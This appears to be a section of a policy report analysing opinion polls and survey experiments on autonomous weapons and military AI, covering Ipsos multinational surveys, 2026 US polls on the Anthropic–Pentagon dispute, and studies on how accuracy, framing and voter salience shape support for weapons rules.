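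In January 2017, 56% of respondents opposed fully autonomous weapons. By late 2018, opposition had risen to 61% across 26 countries, with 22% in favour, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019). Opinion had barely changed by the third survey, which covered 20,505 adults in 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports 61% opposed, 21% in favour and 17% with no opinion.

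The difference between the first and third surveys may partly come from the ages of the people sampled. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* shows that the 2017 sample stopped at age 64, while the third survey included people up to 74. In the third survey, 69% of those aged 50 to 74 opposed these weapons, compared with 54% of those under 35.

Opposition was strongest in Sweden (76%), Turkey (73%) and Hungary (70%). India was the only country where a majority, 56%, supported the weapons. But Ipsos interviewed only about 500 people there, and they were more urban, educated or affluent than Indians in general. The samples from China, Russia, Brazil, Turkey and several other countries were skewed in the same way, so the survey represents people with internet access better than the world's population as a whole.

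Ipsos asked opponents for their reasons and allowed more than one answer. Two thirds said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% that the weapons would be unaccountable, 42% that they might malfunction, and only 24% that they would be illegal.

The question is reasonably fair, though the word "moral" may have influenced some answers. Its main limitation is that it covers the use of the weapons but not a treaty. Someone can oppose their use and still want their own army to have them in case an enemy does.

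### American polls in 2026

Many Americans seem to take roughly that position. Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026, two days before President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, paid for the poll and published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The poll found that 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% wanted it to research them but not deploy them, and 13% opposed even research. When the pollsters mentioned defending against enemies who might use such weapons, 71% agreed that the country should research and develop them.

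In the same poll, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and Democrats and Republicans were equally in favour. Taken literally, this is stricter than the coalition's treaty, which wouldn't require a person to approve each target, but most respondents had probably not thought about automatic guns that shoot down missiles.

A Morning Consult poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation used softer wording. Rocco (2026), in *New Poll*, reports that 75% of 2,200 adults wanted decisions about lethal force to involve meaningful human judgment "rather than being left entirely to AI systems". Hardly any official defends leaving such decisions entirely to AI, and the Pentagon could agree with the 75% and cite its existing directive.

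The Anthropic dispute gave respondents a harder choice, because the government opposed the company. Besides ITIF, two organisations published polls on the dispute in March. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters, and a poll by the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026) surveyed 1,251 likely voters.

| Poll | Date (2026) | Choice | For the company | For the government |
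|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25 February | Companies may restrict uses, or must give the military full access | 53% | 29% |
| Demand Progress | 6–8 March | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% | — |
| Change Research | 8–12 March | The company decides, the two sides compromise, or the military can use any important technology | 42% | 17% |
| Change Research | 8–12 March | Anthropic's position or Hegseth's | 47% | 31% |

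In every poll that published figures for both sides, more people sided with the company. But its share fell to 42% when people could also choose a compromise, which 23% did. Some of the support for companies in the other polls evidently came from people who would have chosen a compromise if offered one.

Opinion also became more partisan. In the February poll, 44% of Republicans who knew of the dispute called a penalty on Anthropic necessary and 39% called it overreach. In March, 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth and 14% with Anthropic, while Democrats backed Anthropic by 78% to 4%. Trump had taken a side between the polls, and the March question named Hegseth, which gave Republicans two new reasons to answer along party lines. The polls questioned different groups, so it is impossible to say how many people changed their minds.

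### Support for other military uses of AI

Most polls on military AI are about killer robots or Anthropic. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey about six different uses. Ipsos conducted it in January 2026 with 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated each use from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses were non-lethal, such as analysing satellite images to find supply routes. The other three were suggesting targets for air strikes, proposing attack options during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

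The system without human intervention was the least popular use in every country, which supports the treaty campaign. But its average rating was below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain (3.89). People gave higher ratings to AI that picks out targets for air strikes. The coalition has recently begun to campaign on such decision-support systems, and it can't assume that the majority in the Ipsos surveys will support it on this issue.

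These results appear much more favourable to autonomous weapons than the 61% opposition of 2021, but the two questions differ. The 2026 item described a *defence* system attacking enemy units, while the older question described lethal weapons that choose their own targets. A rating of 4 can also mean indifference. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came between the surveys and may have softened opinion, but the data are not enough to distinguish such a change from the effect of the wording.

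Of the beliefs Jungherr and colleagues examined, thinking that AI benefits society best predicted support for military AI in general. Each extra point on the seven-point scale for this belief went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for favouring the use of military force. Moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support across the six uses, but people with stronger objections were clearly less supportive of the fully autonomous system.

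People who saw more risk in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use. This may be because people who think AI is powerful and dangerous want their own army to have it before a rival does, though a survey taken at one point in time can't confirm that. Still, the finding gives campaigners reason to doubt that alarm about AI will also turn people against military AI, as the hosts of *Warning Shots* seem to hope.

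### Horowitz and Carpenter on context

openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* describes Carpenter's 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, in which 55% opposed autonomous weapons. Her question gave no information about what the weapons could do. The political scientist Michael Horowitz wondered whether opposition would last once politicians started making arguments for them, and published an experiment on this in 2016.

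Horowitz asked some respondents a plain question like Carpenter's, and 48% were opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. Other respondents first read a randomly assigned scenario. In some scenarios the weapons protected American troops, and in some they were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more necessary. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a talk in which Horowitz said that moral qualms "go away" when people learn that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology. Gallup similarly found in 2025 that American support for developing AI-enabled weapons depended on whether other nations developed them first.

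Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience. Carpenter objected that the scenarios gave only reasons to support the weapons. None mentioned civilian deaths, robots running out of control or a greater likelihood of war, all of which her own respondents had raised unprompted. She compared the method to asking about torture after telling people that a bomb is about to go off and torture works. She pointed out that 50% still opposed the weapons after hearing that they were necessary and effective. That 50% and the 48% from the plain question presumably come from different measures, since Horowitz found that such framing raised support.

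Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that some respondents had read that the weapons were *not* more effective. Because people already opposed the weapons, he had left out a version describing them as less effective, which would have shown little about how firm the opposition was. He added that a plain question has its own bias, since a pacifist will say no to any weapon, autonomous or not.

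Carpenter and Horowitz were largely measuring different things. Carpenter's question shows what people think before anyone tries to persuade them, which is probably closer to what "public conscience" means in law. Horowitz's shows how far a government could shift their views. Neither study gave people a realistic sample of arguments, because in an actual debate they would hear from both sides. But Horowitz's result is more worrying for a campaign that needs public support to last through a war.

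### Error rates, responsibility and dignity

In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, three researchers in Prague, tested specific arguments from the treaty debate. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. To strike a suspected training camp in a village, the commander could use either a drone flown by a human pilot or one that chose its own target. Each respondent read one of five versions of the story and then said which drone they preferred.

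Only 7% of respondents who were given no information about mistakes preferred the autonomous drone to the piloted one. Other respondents read how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents. The study reports the results as odds ratios. A group's odds are the number who preferred the autonomous drone divided by the number who preferred the piloted one, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. Starting from 7%, the ratios imply roughly the percentages below.

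| Information about mistakes | Odds ratio against the row above | Implied preference for the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 7% |
| Both drones equally likely to err | 2.0 | about 13% |
| Piloted drone somewhat more likely to err | 10.2 | about 60% |
| Piloted drone much more likely to err | 1.2 (not statistically significant) | about 65% |

A modest advantage in accuracy turned overwhelming rejection into majority support. But respondents in a separate survey of 300 Americans expected an autonomous drone to be less accurate than a piloted one, putting the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% and 37% respectively. If armies could show convincingly that their autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes, campaigners who had relied on the danger of malfunction would lose much of their support.

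Accuracy explains only part of the preference for human pilots. When the two drones were equally accurate, about seven in eight people wanted the human pilot. About a third still did when the pilot was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake. Some of them may have distrusted the figures, but many seem to object to the machine itself.

Telling people that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians had no measurable effect on their willingness to choose the autonomous drone, compared with telling them only that the risks were equal. People did see a problem with accountability, but they didn't base their choice on it. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone.

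Human dignity, the coalition's central moral argument, did a little better. People who cared more about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many set that concern aside when the drone was more accurate. When asked directly, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a computer program and by a remote pilot, but 41% thought the program was less ethical. Some people seem to have a moral objection that they don't describe in terms of dignity.

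This is hard to reconcile with the Ipsos survey, where two thirds of opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill. The results probably differ because Ipsos let people reject the weapons without giving anything up. In the Nigerian scenario, someone would bomb the village either way, and respondents who insisted on a human pilot were accepting more civilian deaths. A treaty negotiator could reasonably say that the Ipsos question is more relevant, because governments don't have to assume that the strike will happen. But an army that wants autonomous weapons will present the public with a choice like the one in the Nigerian scenario.

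Accuracy also affects public opinion outside the United States. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting mistakes affected support in much the same way in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This doesn't contradict Horowitz's finding about rivals, which concerned the weapons an adversary has, not the kind of adversary it is.

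### Whether the name "killer robots" scares people

Supporters of autonomous weapons sometimes blame public opposition on films such as *The Terminator* and on a campaign name that recalls them. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this in a 2018 study of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which they summarised for the political science site Good Authority. They varied whether the question used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked participants which science fiction films and programmes they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons, so that they would already have robots in mind, and the other half answered it afterwards.

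Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only the people who had seen the most science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more so if they had just been thinking about films, but there are too few of them to explain a national majority. In an earlier analysis, Carpenter also found that support for a ban campaign was the same whether or not she called it the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

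Rosert and Sauer's worry about the name therefore seems misplaced for the public, but they were thinking mainly of diplomats, whom nobody has tested. The study also suggests that the name doesn't increase public support for the campaign, though Carpenter thought it did attract press coverage.

### How much the issue matters to voters

A politician who wants to be re-elected gives more weight to people who would change their vote over an issue, so a policy with majority support in polls can still lose votes. For example, a senator might have a million voters, of whom 750,000 want limits on military AI, 150,000 oppose them, perhaps because they work for arms companies, and 100,000 have no opinion. Supporters outnumber opponents five to one, but if 1% of supporters and 8% of opponents would change their vote over the issue, backing the limits gains the senator 7,500 votes and loses 12,000.

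If campaigners persuaded all 100,000 people without an opinion, and 1% of them voted on the issue, as existing supporters do, the campaign would gain only 1,000 votes. Raising the share of existing supporters who vote on the issue from 1% to 2% would add 7,500, enough to change the senator's calculation. The numbers are invented, but they show why a modest number of people phoning the senator's office may help a campaign more than another poll with a 75% majority.

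No public poll appears to have asked voters to rank military AI against issues such as prices, health care or immigration. Indirect evidence suggests it would have ranked low, at least at the start of 2026. In late February, when the Anthropic dispute was already national news, ITIF found that 12% of Americans had heard a lot about it and 56% had heard little or nothing. Awareness probably rose after the blacklisting and the QuitGPT boycott. But 30% also had no opinion on supply chain risk designations, and people rarely base their vote on a measure they have no opinion about.

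AI in general worries far more people. A July 2026 YouGov poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 73% didn't trust it to make ethical decisions. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, a weaker position than PauseAI's.

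Someone can worry about human extinction and still vote based on the price of petrol. If AI became a voting issue, it might be because of jobs or safety, and a candidate could satisfy most voters who care about AI without mentioning weapons.

### Whether leaders follow public opinion

Politicians and voters often agree about wars, but that doesn't show who influenced whom. Leaders may have persuaded the public, or both may have reacted to the same attack. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo avoided this problem in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2020) by running an experiment on members of the Israeli parliament. Each member considered a crisis in which the country might use military force, and was randomly assigned to read that the public supported or opposed using force.

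The parliamentarians were more willing to use force when they had read that the public was in favour, and they believed that defying public opinion would be politically damaging. In a second experiment, citizens in Israel and the United States judged parties or candidates whose positions varied at random. Security policy affected their choices about as much as economic policy did. Voters can therefore influence military decisions both because politicians in office fear defying public opinion and because voters can replace them.

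This is good evidence that democratic leaders care what the public thinks about going to war, but it only partly applies to weapons rules. Voters will remember who started a war, but few will notice a clause dropped from a defence bill. Security also dominates Israeli politics to an unusual degree. And the experimenters told the parliamentarians what the public wanted, whereas a senator who hears about a poll from an advocacy group can doubt it or find another with different wording.

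Governments' conduct in Geneva suggests that they can easily ignore public opinion on weapons rules. In 2018, 74% of South Koreans and 78% of Turks told Ipsos that they opposed autonomous weapons, among the highest figures in the countries surveyed. Yet both governments preferred a non-binding agreement in November 2026. The surveys were old by then, but opinion probably had not reversed in both countries.

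In the United States, politicians may be responding to their own party's voters instead of the public as a whole. In the July YouGov poll, 55% of Americans opposed raising the defence budget to $1.14 trillion and 30% supported it, but among Republicans 65% were in favour. The Republican-led House passed a bill of about that size the same month. In the Anthropic dispute, the Republican legislators who voted down Sam Liccardo's amendment also disagreed with a plurality of Americans but not with most Republicans. A campaign that raises national support from 60% to 70% by winning over more Democrats may therefore change no votes in Congress.

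No published study appears to measure whether protests, letters or calls have changed any official's position on AI, military or civilian. The nearest evidence comes from other subjects. In an experiment published in 2015, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents phone randomly chosen Michigan state legislators about an anti-bullying bill, and the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Few people lobby against anti-bullying bills, so the effect would probably be smaller for a bill that the Pentagon opposed. An AI group could test this fairly cheaply by randomly choosing which congressional offices its members call before a vote, then comparing how lawmakers who received calls voted with how the others did.
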